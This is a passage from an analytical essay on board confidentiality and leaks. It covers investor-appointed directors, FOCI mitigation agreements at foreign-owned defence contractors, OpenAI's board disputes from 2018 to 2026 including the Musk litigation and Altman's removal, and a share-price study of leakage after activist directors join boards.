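A director can see almost all of a company's information. An investor can see what its director sees if it had the power to put him on the board or if he also runs the investor's affairs. Neither may freely pass the information to outsiders. Laster and Zeberkiewicz describe this as permission to share within a silo but not outside it. Simon Michael met both conditions, since his fund had chosen him and he managed it, so he could hardly have kept Shocking's finances from the fund. Littelfuse was outside the silo and on the other side of a negotiation.

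If an investor receives unpublished information through its director, the law treats the investor as an insider and restricts its trading. Fioravanti thought most activist investors would therefore prefer not to receive such information. The restriction is a useful deterrent at a listed company, but a much weaker one at a private company, where investors seldom trade.

Most of the rulings in favour of investors come from disputes over evidence, where the investor was already in court and the judge had to decide whether the company could withhold its lawyers' advice. That is a narrower question than whether a director breaches his duty by telling his sponsor about a product plan. Fioravanti acknowledged that the court has no bright-line rule, and left open that sharing might be acceptable in other situations. One of the cases he discussed, *Kerbawy v. McDonnell* (2015), concerned unremarkable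 documents at a private company whose board itself often shared confidential information with shareholders, and nobody there could point convincingly to any harm.

The results favour large investors. A venture capital fund with a contractual seat can learn what its director knows, while an activist whose candidate won an open election cannot, although the fund may be better placed to exploit the information. One reason for the difference is that a company granting a seat by contract can insist on confidentiality terms in the same document, and the court in *Moore* relied on the absence of any such term. An AI company that gives a board seat to an investor with a stake in a rival would be unwise to omit those terms.

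### William Ackman's open letters

Unlike Michael and Teno, William Ackman meant the public to see what he disclosed. He gave a news outlet his letters about J.C. Penney's search for a chief executive, and he put his name to them.

There is a fair case for Ackman. J.C. Penney's shareholders had an obvious interest in whether the board was choosing well. Unlike Michael, who had tried to help Littelfuse, Ackman gave no single investor an advantage over the rest. The other directors knew who had spoken and could answer him, so the company didn't need to search for the source, as Hewlett-Packard had done in an investigation that ruined careers. Delaware judges also accept that a director who has lost an argument may take his criticism to shareholders.

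But along with his criticism, Ackman's letters described the board's discussions. These were not his alone to release, and his colleagues had thought they were speaking in private. Candidates for the job could also read how badly the board was divided. Noble made roughly this distinction in the judgment that the court later vacated. He said that a dissenting director may challenge the majority in front of other shareholders, but that an internal disagreement will not generally entitle him to release confidential information.

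Ackman could have said publicly that he had lost confidence in the search without describing the board's discussions. He could also have resigned first and explained his disagreement in a letter, which J.C. Penney would have had to publish under the disclosure rules that the SEC had enforced against Hewlett-Packard. Either way, shareholders would have learned the fact they most needed, that a director whose fund owned nearly a fifth of the company thought the board was getting the decision wrong.

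## Defence contractors under foreign ownership: boards that handle classified work

Federal rules forbid a foreign-owned American defence contractor to show classified information to its owner, or to the directors who represent the owner, without government authorisation. Carl Icahn's funds could argue that their employee on Illumina's board was free to tell them what he had read, but a foreign owner cannot argue this about classified information. A board can therefore be responsible for secret work that some of its members are not allowed to know about.

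### Why foreign ownership is a problem

An owner can normally choose the directors, replace the managers and ask for almost any document. A foreign owner could use these powers to obtain American military secrets or make the company perform badly on a classified contract. But the US government wants foreign investment in its defence suppliers, so it permits foreign ownership under certain conditions.

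The current rule is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It uses the term "foreign ownership, control or influence" for a foreign interest's power, whether or not it has been used, to direct a company's affairs in a way that could give unauthorized access to classified information or harm the company's performance of classified contracts. Officials consider share ownership, debts, contracts, income from abroad and any ability to influence the choice of even one director.

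A company in this position cannot start classified work until it has agreed protective measures with the government. An existing contractor can keep its clearance while it negotiates in good faith, provided no classified information appears to be at risk. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the system for the Department of Defense and many other agencies.

### The four main arrangements

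The arrangement depends mostly on how much power the foreign owner has over the board. This comparison draws on the rule and on DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide for contractors.

| Arrangement | Foreign owner's position | Who sits on the board | Who must have clearance | What the owner may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority stake, no right to a seat | Nobody representing the owner | No extra directors | Ordinary shareholder information |
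| Security control agreement | Minority stake with a right to a seat | The owner's representative and at least one outside director | Outside directors and any executives on the security committee | Unclassified business information |
| Special security agreement | Ownership or effective control | Three outside directors, one or two executives, and one or two representatives of the owner | Outside directors and the executives on the board | Unclassified business information |
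| Proxy agreement | Ownership or effective control | Three proxy holders and any directors they appoint | Proxy holders and managers in sensitive posts | Mainly financial data, and matters that need its consent |

Outside directors under these rules must meet a stricter test than ordinary independent directors. They must be US citizens living in the United States, hold a clearance as high as the company's own, and have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or its foreign owner. The owner's representatives, whom the rules call inside directors, have no clearance.

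DCSA illustrates the use of a board resolution with a British national who owns 10 per cent of a company and cannot appoint a director. The board identifies the shareholder and certifies that he will not have access to classified information and that the company can effectively deny him access. A companion rule for government agencies, the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, also has the board certify that such a shareholder will not hold a post from which he could influence classified contracts. The board renews its certification every year.

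A security control agreement suits, for example, a Danish corporation that owns 25 per cent of a contractor and has the right to a board seat. According to the Department of Energy, the owner still has a say in the business through an inside director but may not receive classified or controlled information. DCSA slides from 2023 describe the outside directors as balancing the owner's representatives.

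Under a special security agreement, a foreign owner with control can have representatives on the board, but not a majority. The government accepts more risk under this arrangement, so it may restrict the company's access to the most sensitive categories: top secret material, special access programmes, certain intelligence, communications security and nuclear weapons data. Before granting access to these categories, officials must decide that it is consistent with the national interest. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) removed this step for some companies with owners in allied countries.

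Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives its votes to three cleared US citizens, called proxy holders, who sit on the board and may appoint or remove the other directors. DCSA's template *Proxy Agreement* lets the owner propose the first three, but DCSA must approve them. The remaining proxy holders nominate any replacement. The owner can veto a nominee, but after three vetoes in a row the third nominee joins if DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals for good reason. The owner can dismiss a proxy holder only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or with DCSA's permission for breaking the agreement. The owner still decides on mergers, major asset sales, certain pledges of assets, dissolution and bankruptcy. A voting trust works in much the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares.

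Leonardo DRS, a US defence company with an Italian majority owner, has a proxy agreement. Leonardo DRS (2025) reported that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had approved an amended version in March 2025. The parties are the Department of Defense, the owner, the company and the proxy holders. By contrast, when a director signs a confidentiality agreement with an ordinary company, usually only the company can enforce it.

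### The security committee and the excluded directors

Every arrangement except the board resolution requires the board to have a permanent government security committee. Its members are the outside directors or proxy holders and any executives on the board who have clearance. They oversee the protection of classified information and must make sure the company investigates violations promptly and reports them to the government. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* says outside directors and proxy holders should attend quarterly meetings of both the board and this committee.

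The company's security officer advises the committee and attends its meetings. Under the proxy template, management cannot remove the officer without the committee chairman's consent. A similar arrangement would have helped the two worried investigators at Hewlett-Packard, because their complaints went to the people running the search.

The committee discusses classified information in closed session, and only people it designates may read the minutes. The rule requires anyone given classified information to have both a clearance and a "need to know", meaning that they need the information for the classified work.

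People in official positions who have no clearance may have to accept formal exclusion from classified information, which companies impose by resolution. *Industrial Security*, a collection of documents for security officers from the Florida working group FISWG, lists standard exclusion forms for an officer and for a parent organisation. The owner accepts these limits as a condition of the company's classified work. Directors therefore know in advance what kind of information they will not receive, whereas FairXchange's directors cut out a colleague in secret.

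### Visits, email and offices

Excluding a director from a meeting would achieve little if he could ask an engineer about it at lunch. The proxy template therefore regulates contact between the company and its owner's group:

- **Visits.** A designated proxy holder must approve each visit in advance, on a written request that explains its purpose. This applies in both directions and to meetings elsewhere, and the committee can extend it to video calls. Staff may meet socially without permission but must report it afterwards.
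- **Long stays.** A visit of more than 30 consecutive business days, or visits totalling more than 200 days in a year, also need DCSA's approval.
- **Electronic communications.** The company must give DCSA a plan of its networks that shows which ones it shares with the owner and how it protects the others. The plan covers telephone and video calls as well as email.
- **Offices and staff.** The company may not share premises with its owner's group, and the group may not recruit its employees without the committee's approval.

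The agency's guide applies similar controls to special security agreements, although its rules for routine visits are less strict.

### An example: a fault in a classified product

Suppose a US company with a British parent makes a device that warns pilots of approaching missiles. Its engineers discover that the device fails to detect one type of missile. The government has classified the device's performance as secret. The company has a special security agreement and a board of seven: three outside directors, two executives with clearance and two representatives of the parent.

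The engineers tell their manager and the security officer, and the company informs its military customer. The security committee's five members then meet in closed session and hear which missile the device misses, how often it fails and how the engineers propose to repair it. The parent's two representatives do not attend or see the minutes.

The full board still has to approve the spending. The parent's representatives can hear that a contract will cost $30 million more and finish six months late, if those facts are unclassified. They can also ask whether the committee is satisfied with the repair. If the existence of the fault is classified, they may learn only that the company's costs have risen. They can tell the parent what they have heard, and the extra cost will appear in the accounts.

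The two British directors must therefore vote on $30 million without knowing what is wrong. They have to rely on their five colleagues, who do receive the kind of technical facts that Boeing's directors never saw. Giving the whole board an ordinary summary would be easier, but it might leave no director able to question the engineers.

Under a proxy agreement, the parent would have nobody on the board. It would see the cost in the company's financial reports and could send written questions to the proxy holders. To discuss it in person, it would have to wait for the annual meeting unless all the proxy holders agreed to meet sooner, and DCSA would have to approve the agenda. If the company needed to sell a division to pay for the repair, the proxy holders would have to consult the parent and get its consent without revealing classified details.

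The arrangement becomes much more awkward if the parent supplied the faulty part. The parent's engineers may be the best people to repair it, but the company cannot give them classified information unless the contract provides for it and the responsible government agency authorises it in writing. Even unclassified technical drawings may need an export licence. Pilots could be flying with a faulty device while the company waits for permission.

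### What is known about breaches

DCSA meets the security committee at least once a year to review compliance, practical problems and possible changes to the controls. The committee's chairman submits an annual report describing every act of noncompliance, "whether inadvertent or intentional", and what the company did about it. Under the proxy template, the chairman and chief executive submit the report together, and it must list every transfer of classified or export-controlled information to the owner's group. DCSA can inspect the visit records and the committee's minutes.

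These reports would be the best evidence of how well the system works, but the rule does not require anyone to publish them, so outsiders cannot use them to work out how often an owner or an excluded director has learned something secret. Even the number of companies involved is hard to establish. The Department of Defense (2014) used figures of 5 security control agreements, 16 special security agreements and 9 proxy agreements to estimate the cost of vetting directors in 2011. Those figures are old and may cover only the agreements that needed directors vetted that year.

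The lack of a public breach rate does not mean that breaches are rare. The agreement obliges everyone to report violations, but a parent company that learned a secret from a careless executive would have little incentive to report it.

In May 2026 the Department of Defense proposed extending its checks on foreign ownership to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, except those for commercial products and services. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026), was open for comment until 6 July. DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026) estimates that it would bring in tens of thousands of contractors. The proposal suggests that the government finds the checks useful, but it is only weak evidence that they prevent leaks, since the government may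 simply have few alternatives.

### What ordinary boards lack

Any company, including an AI company, could set up a closed committee, but it could not give itself the government powers that support this one.

The government investigates outside directors and proxy holders before they receive classified information. Anyone at a contractor who holds a clearance must also report foreign travel and contacts under a 2020 Department of Defense rule. An ordinary company relies much more on what candidates disclose about themselves. James Craigie, for example, did not mention his friend in Church & Dwight's questionnaire.

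A director who leaks classified information may also go to prison. The company can lose its clearance and its classified contracts, and the government can bar it from all federal contracts. The company therefore has a strong reason to control its directors, though perhaps also to play down a breach. By comparison, Shocking Technologies proved in court that a director had leaked, but the company recovered only minor costs.

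DCSA is an outside inspector, which neither Hewlett-Packard nor Deutsche Telekom had when they searched for their leakers. It can examine the records without waiting for a scandal, and the Department of Defense can impose safeguards beyond those in the agreement.

Directors of a defence contractor also have clearer instructions about what to keep secret. Government officials decide what is classified, and each classified contract comes with guidance on which facts need protection. Delaware's duty of confidentiality comes with no such guidance. Unlike ordinary directors, proxy holders are required by their agreement to put the US national interest first, and to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders where the two do not conflict.

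These powers protect only certain kinds of information. If an inside director tells a reporter that the board is quarrelling over the chief executive, he has probably revealed nothing classified. The company would have to deal with him under the same uncertain law as any other company.

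## OpenAI, 2018 to 2026: a director close to a rival, and board papers made public

No government vets the directors of frontier AI companies the way DCSA vets outside directors at foreign-owned defence contractors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relied largely on trust. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Elon Musk and had children with him, was a director from 2020 to 2023. She left when Musk was starting a competing company. Later in 2023, four other directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. They had warned almost nobody beforehand because they feared a leak.

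Much of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. A January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, gives the background. Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors, and moved its staff and most of its technology there. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Musk, who had donated about $38 million, claimed that the others had betrayed the charity's purpose. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he wanted to damage a competitor. Witnesses testified under oath, but each side chose messages that supported its case.

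### A go-between, 2016 to 2020

Zilis, a venture capitalist who specialised in AI, became an informal adviser to OpenAI in 2016, offering ten hours a week without pay. She met Musk there and later took jobs at his companies. In 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise money, she carried messages between Musk and the other three. She testified that the founders "were kind of bad at speaking to each other sometimes" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). Everyone involved knew that she worked for Musk. Brockman emailed her when he wanted to assure Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

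Musk resigned from OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018. Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself. She added that the "trust game is about to get tricky" and asked how to do right by him, as Gold reported in *How a mother of Elon Musk’s children became a key witness*. Musk told her to stay close and friendly but said he would actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. In another exchange on the day he resigned, Zilis suggested that Musk might be able to recruit Sutskever.

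OpenAI's lawyers presented these messages as evidence that Musk had a source inside the company. Zilis said she had been trying to find out whether Musk still wanted to be involved. She said he and the other founders were going through a "weird half breakup", but they were still meeting and he was still giving money.

The ruling supports part of her explanation. When Musk left the board, he agreed to keep donating and advising, and he paid for OpenAI's offices until September 2020. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement the following March. So OpenAI's leaders can't have regarded all their plans as secret from him.

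Still, Zilis's worry about a "trust game" suggests that she wasn't only trying to keep two friends on speaking terms. She also acknowledged that after Musk left the board she sometimes told him and his aide Sam Teller what was happening at OpenAI, according to Local News Matters. The January ruling's passage on the period around the subsidiary's creation states that "those close to Musk received intel on OpenAI's plans", but does not name these people.

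The messages show that Zilis was willing to pass information to Musk in 2018, and her testimony shows that she did pass some. But she did not join the board until 2020, so any obligation of confidentiality she had in 2018 would have come from an agreement or from the circumstances in which she learned something, not from a director's duty of loyalty. The ruling calls her a board member when it describes emails from 2017, but she had not yet joined the board.

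### Her years as a director

Altman invited Zilis onto the board, knowing that she worked for Musk. He probably did not know about the text. She served until 2023 and approved two multibillion-dollar deals with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

OpenAI alleged that Zilis had kept Musk informed. One of its lawyers, William Savitt, said her relationship with Musk put her in a position to communicate information to him, "which she did", but he did not say when in the remark quoted in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (OPB, 2026) reports that OpenAI's team also used messages that appeared to show Zilis telling Musk about the company's decisions after he had left its board. OPB describes her as a board member at the time, but the best-known message came two years before she became one. OpenAI also alleged that,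 while she was a director, she knew before the public did that Musk was planning a competitor.

Zilis denied passing on board information. When a lawyer asked whether it was part of her job to funnel information to Musk while she was a director, she answered, "Certainly not." She testified that after joining the board she did not discuss her work there with him, and that their relationship did not affect her conduct as a director. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) quotes her as telling the court that her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity.

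Her voting record gives the denial limited support. She voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which Musk strongly criticised, so she was not simply following his wishes. But a director can vote against a friend's wishes and still tell him what the board discussed.

The evidence for the allegation is also weaker than it first appears. The texts that Gold and Hinchliffe quote from her time as a director are to a friend, about her resignation. None of them shows her sending Musk a board paper or describing a meeting. That does not clear her, since she and Musk saw each other often and could have talked without leaving a record. Rajat Gupta's prosecutors faced the same difficulty with his calls to Raj Rajaratnam, but they could infer what he had said from Galleon's trades. OpenAI had no comparable evidence of what Musk had heard.

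Zilis's credibility therefore mattered, and reporters disagreed about it. Sarah Eddy, who cross-examined her for OpenAI, repeatedly compared her answers with those in her deposition, the sworn interview she gave before the trial. *Musk altman trial shivon zilis testimony* (techyes, 2026), a courtroom report, was sceptical because she several times seemed to remember things helpful to Musk that she had not remembered at the deposition. Local News Matters described her as composed and generally willing to accept what the documents recorded.

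### The relationship the board did not know about

Zilis had twins with Musk in 2021 by in vitro fertilisation. She testified that she and Musk had a brief romantic encounter years earlier, and that he offered to donate sperm when he noticed that she had no children. They agreed to keep his role confidential, and she did not tell the board.

In July 2022 a news outlet told Zilis it was about to report that Musk was the father. She said she then told Altman and Brockman, but Brockman remembered learning it from public reporting. He testified that Zilis had described her relationship with Musk as entirely platonic, that other directors wanted her to leave, and that he and Altman voted to let her stay. "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control," he said.

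The decision was risky because Musk had left after failing to get control of OpenAI and had talked about building his own AI laboratory at Tesla. The board could have asked Zilis to agree to stay out of discussions about recruitment, unreleased models and anything else that Musk might use. Delaware's courts let a company and a director agree on such limits, as *Pearl City* explains. Brockman's testimony suggests that he and Altman relied on her to manage the conflict herself.

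The same board handled another conflict more conventionally. When OpenAI considered buying electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company, Altman and Brockman disclosed their financial interests in the company to the other directors and did not vote. Zilis disliked the proposal, which she called a big bet on a speculative technology.

James Craigie's concealed friendship at Church & Dwight led to a penalty because the company had told shareholders he was independent. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so the SEC's rules on such statements did not apply. The other directors had to judge whether the Musk connection was acceptable, and they could not do so until the press found out.

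### Her resignation

Zilis texted a friend, "Have to resign OpenAI board btw", and explained that Musk's "effort has become well known". An article on the website Sarkari Forms dates the text to February 2023. In another message she wrote that when the father of your babies starts a competitor and will recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done". The friend suggested that Musk put her on the new company's board instead. According to her deposition, Zilis left after a phone call in which Altman told her what he had heard about Musk's plans. Musk launched the company, xAI, later in 2023.

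The wording of the first text suggests that she already knew about Musk's plans when other people found out. If so, OpenAI could fairly complain that she had not told the company. A director who learns that someone close to her intends to hire the company's staff has a conflict of interest from that moment, even if she never discloses anything confidential from the board. The messages do not show how long she had known. Microsoft had agreed to its $10 billion investment only the month before, so she may have helped decide on OpenAI's largest deal while knowing that Musk planned to compete with the company.

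### How the trial ended

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine-member jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

Neither the jury nor the judge found that Zilis had leaked information or broken a duty to OpenAI. The jurors answered only questions about the time limits, according to the verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). OpenAI had also argued that Musk did not deserve to win because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business. The jury did not rule on that defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Zilis was not a defendant. She had sued alongside Musk but withdrew before the trial, and OpenAI's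 counterclaims were against him.

The verdict does not settle the question indirectly either. The time limits depended on what Musk knew, or should have known, by certain dates between August 2021 and August 2022 (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to show that Zilis had kept him informed, since that would weaken his excuse for waiting to sue. But the jurors could have reached the same verdict from Altman's emails to Musk and OpenAI's public announcements, without believing that Zilis had told him anything. Musk said he would appeal, but an appeal about time limits would be unlikely to decide what she told him.

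Musk's 2018 reply to Zilis also suggests that secrets can reach a competitor through hiring, so a company that worries about rivals cannot concentrate on its board alone. Three or four researchers who changed jobs could have taken much more technical knowledge to Tesla than a director who read board summaries. Years later, Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets about data centres. The trial court dismissed that case twice, and xAI was appealing in the summer of 2026.

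### Reid Hoffman and Microsoft

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in March 2023, soon after Zilis decided to resign. He was also a director of Microsoft and a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm. In 2022 he had helped to found Inflection AI, which built its own chatbot. Hoffman said publicly that he was leaving to avoid conflicts between his seat at OpenAI and his investments in other AI companies. No one had accused him of misusing information when he left.

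Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board although he ran Quora, whose Poe app offered chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because people who know enough about AI to question a frontier company's managers have often founded, funded or advised another company in the field. A board that excludes people with these ties may struggle to find directors who understand a safety report.

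The departures also changed who could control the board. The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Zilis and Hoffman left, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, followed in July to run for president. That left six members, so four directors could now remove the chief executive.

Microsoft had no board seat at that point, but after the events of November 2023 it got the right to send an observer. A Microsoft employee could therefore hear OpenAI's board discuss its plans without owing OpenAI a director's duties. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to its own customers but was also developing AI products that competed with OpenAI's.

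The seat probably added little to Microsoft's technical knowledge. Microsoft's contracts already gave it extensive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the two companies jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed risky models before release. According to the January 2026 ruling, Altman had also shared a proposal with Microsoft in February 2022 to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control. An observer would mainly have learned how OpenAI's directors talked about Microsoft, which is useful to know before the next negotiation.

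Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. It told OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Microsoft had another reason to leave, because competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining the two companies' relationship. OpenAI said it would have no more board observers and would instead brief its main partners and investors in regular meetings. Management could decide what to tell them in those meetings, whereas an observer would have received the board's papers. About three weeks after leaving, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report.

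### The removal of Sam Altman

By autumn 2023 the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever told the court he had by then been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year.

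In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever explained how he had raised those concerns with his colleagues. The three independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it to the three directors in a disappearing email because, he said, he was worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

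This secrecy left the directors with few safe ways to check the long document they had about Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had relied on Murati for some of the allegations and had not asked the other people involved whether those allegations were true. Questioning them would have been the normal next step, but any of them could have told Altman.

In May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, Toner gave a similar reason for the board's silence. She said the directors believed that if Altman suspected anything, he would do all he could to undermine them before they could act. They therefore told almost nobody except their lawyers.

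According to an account Brockman posted that night, Murati learned of the decision the evening before the announcement. Altman heard on a video call at noon on Friday 17 November, and Brockman, who chaired the board, learned shortly afterwards that he was losing his seat. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with it. Axios reported that Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, received roughly a minute's notice. Charles Duhigg wrote in *The New Yorker* that December that it had up to 20 minutes. Either way, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no time to influence the decision or prepare for it.

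The secrecy worked only in that nobody stopped the vote. The board then had to defend its decision to employees, investors and Microsoft, none of whom had heard the evidence. It still would not publish the details. Employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them. The following Tuesday Altman was chief executive again, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

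More openness might not have saved the decision. If Microsoft had known a week earlier, it might have backed Altman at once, and the directors might never have reached a vote. They had good reason to hide their plans from Altman while they were investigating him. But they had thought carefully about how to prevent a leak and much less about what to tell people afterwards. They could have prepared a fuller explanation in secret and released it with the announcement.

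The procedure was also questionable. Four directors had excluded the other two from their deliberations, as the boards of Morgans Hotel Group and FairXchange had each done with one director. Judges in Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, generally expect a board that excludes a director to do so openly. Nobody asked a court to apply that rule to Altman's removal, so it is unsettled how the rule applies to OpenAI's nonprofit board.

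### What management did not tell the board

The directors were also unhappy with the information they were receiving. Toner said on the podcast that the board did not know in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after Altman's removal, replied for the company in *The Economist* later that month. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that the model behind it had already been available for more than eight months. Their answer explains why managers may not have considered the launch important enough to raise with the board, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that they had not told the directors.

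Zilis, then a director, supported Toner's account at the trial. She testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about such a large event happening "without any semblance of board communication", as Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. Musk's lawyers called her, and the story helped his case against Altman, but she and Toner had no obvious shared interest in inventing it. It is reasonable to accept that the board as a whole received no notice of ChatGPT's launch. Whether that was a serious failure depends on how much management could have foreseen, since few people expected the product to become so popular.

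In video testimony, Toner also said that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She said she had learned that Microsoft released a version of a model without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, and she objected when GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 without that board's review. Altman had told the directors that the model did not need the review. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she said. Musk's side chose to play this testimony, but it describes the same weakness as the Boeing ruling, in which directors heard about safety when managers thought it convenient.

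Neither Toner nor Zilis claimed that Altman had withheld information because he feared directors would leak it, and Taylor and Summers did not offer that defense of him either. Altman could have made the argument, given how close Zilis was to Musk.

Criticism can easily be confused with a leak, as a disagreement over a published paper shows. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", methods users employ to get round a model's safeguards. Altman told her he was concerned about its content while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The criticism was already public, so she had revealed no board secret. Altman could still object that a director should not embarrass the company, but that is a complaint about loyalty more broadly rather than confidentiality.

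### How long the secrets lasted

Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. *The New York Times*, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed he was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

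The secret therefore lasted about fifteen months after the board learned of it. During that time the directors fell out so badly that several lost their seats, yet none is known to have used the breach against Altman. This is mildly encouraging for those who want boards to receive security information. But many employees also knew, and *The New York Times* did not name its sources, so the episode is weak evidence about directors in particular.

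Sutskever's memo stayed private slightly longer, for about a year and a half, until Keach Hagey described it and the disappearing emails in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. Musk's lawyers later used the memo as an exhibit at Sutskever's deposition, and the transcript became public that autumn. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on the memo at length in *The New Yorker*, together with notes by Dario Amodei, an executive who had left OpenAI to co-found its competitor Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

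The lawsuit also exposed Brockman's private notes. In November 2017 he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, and the judge quoted the line in her January 2026 ruling. Brockman testified that he had never meant anyone else to read the notes and that hearing them in court was very painful.

| Material | Date | When it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's private notes | Autumn 2017 | By January 2026 | Court ruling |
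| Zilis's texts about resigning | February 2023 | May 2026 | Trial exhibit |
| Security breach | Board told in April 2023 | July 2024 | Press report |
| Sutskever's memo | Autumn 2023 | March 2025 | Press report, then court exhibit |

Journalists obtained the papers about the company sooner than the court did, but the lawsuit uncovered messages and notes that people had shared with one friend or with nobody. Parties to an American lawsuit usually have to hand over relevant documents, however private, and Musk's lawyers obtained Sutskever's memo even though he had sent it by disappearing email. The delays don't show how long a typical board secret lasts, because nobody outside OpenAI can count the papers that have stayed private. For example, OpenAI published only a summary of the review that the law firm WilmerHale carried out after Altman's removal. Zilis told the court that this troubled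 her more than anything else about the affair.

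## How often boards leak and what the cases have in common

Nobody knows how often boards leak, because no one has counted the leaks over a given period or the boards that had secrets to keep. Most of the leaks described so far came to light because a reporter published something, investigators traced a trade, or a lawsuit exposed private messages. These cases leave out boards that kept their secrets and leaks that were never discovered, such as a director telling a discreet friend.

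A company can count only the leaks it notices. Hewlett-Packard counted ten in about two years, but a board that hires investigators is not typical. A survey of directors would count only the leaks they know about and are willing to admit. Companies that sell secure websites for board papers benefit when leaks look common, so any count they publish calls for particular caution.

Researchers have looked for evidence of leaks in share prices and prosecutions. Both methods mainly detect leaks of information that somebody could trade on, so they miss most leaks of board deliberations.

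### Share prices after an activist joins the board

*Activist Directors and Agency Costs* (Coffee, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to measuring boardroom leaks. It examines 475 settlement agreements from 2000 to 2015 in which listed companies gave board seats to activist investors, who buy shares in a company and press it to change. The average activist got just under two seats. In about 70 per cent of the agreements, at least one new director was the activist's own employee.

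They then took about 635,000 Forms 8-K from 7,799 companies and calculated how much of the share price movement came before each filing. If a share closes at $10 five days before the filing, $11 the day before and $12 on the day, half of the rise came before the filing day, so the "leakage" is 50 per cent.

The researchers compared filings from the four months before a new director gained access to the boardroom with those from the four months after. They left out the three weeks on either side of that date so that news of the settlement would not distort the result. Leakage rose by 7.5 percentage points more at these companies than at similar companies in the same industry. If the directors' arrival made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred.

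Coffee and colleagues give more prominence to a much larger figure, 25 to 27 points, from an alternative model. That model leaves out every filing where the price first moved in the opposite direction to its overall change, or overshot and then fell back. They adjusted for the missing filings, but 7.5 points is the safer estimate because it includes them, and it comes from the model they call primary. They found no significant effect over a full year.

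Prices moved somewhat earlier on average, which could reflect small leaks at many companies or large ones at a few. Neither figure is therefore the percentage of boards that leak.

Prices can also move early without a leak. A company usually has four business days to file a Form 8-K, so the news may already be public, although the researchers tried to allow for press releases. They also calculate leakage by comparing an early price change over four trading days with the total change over five. Their main method would therefore give an average leakage of about 80 per cent even if a share price moved at random, with no news. As a result, a dull filing can appear to have leaked more than a surprising one. The researchers compared similar types of filing, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

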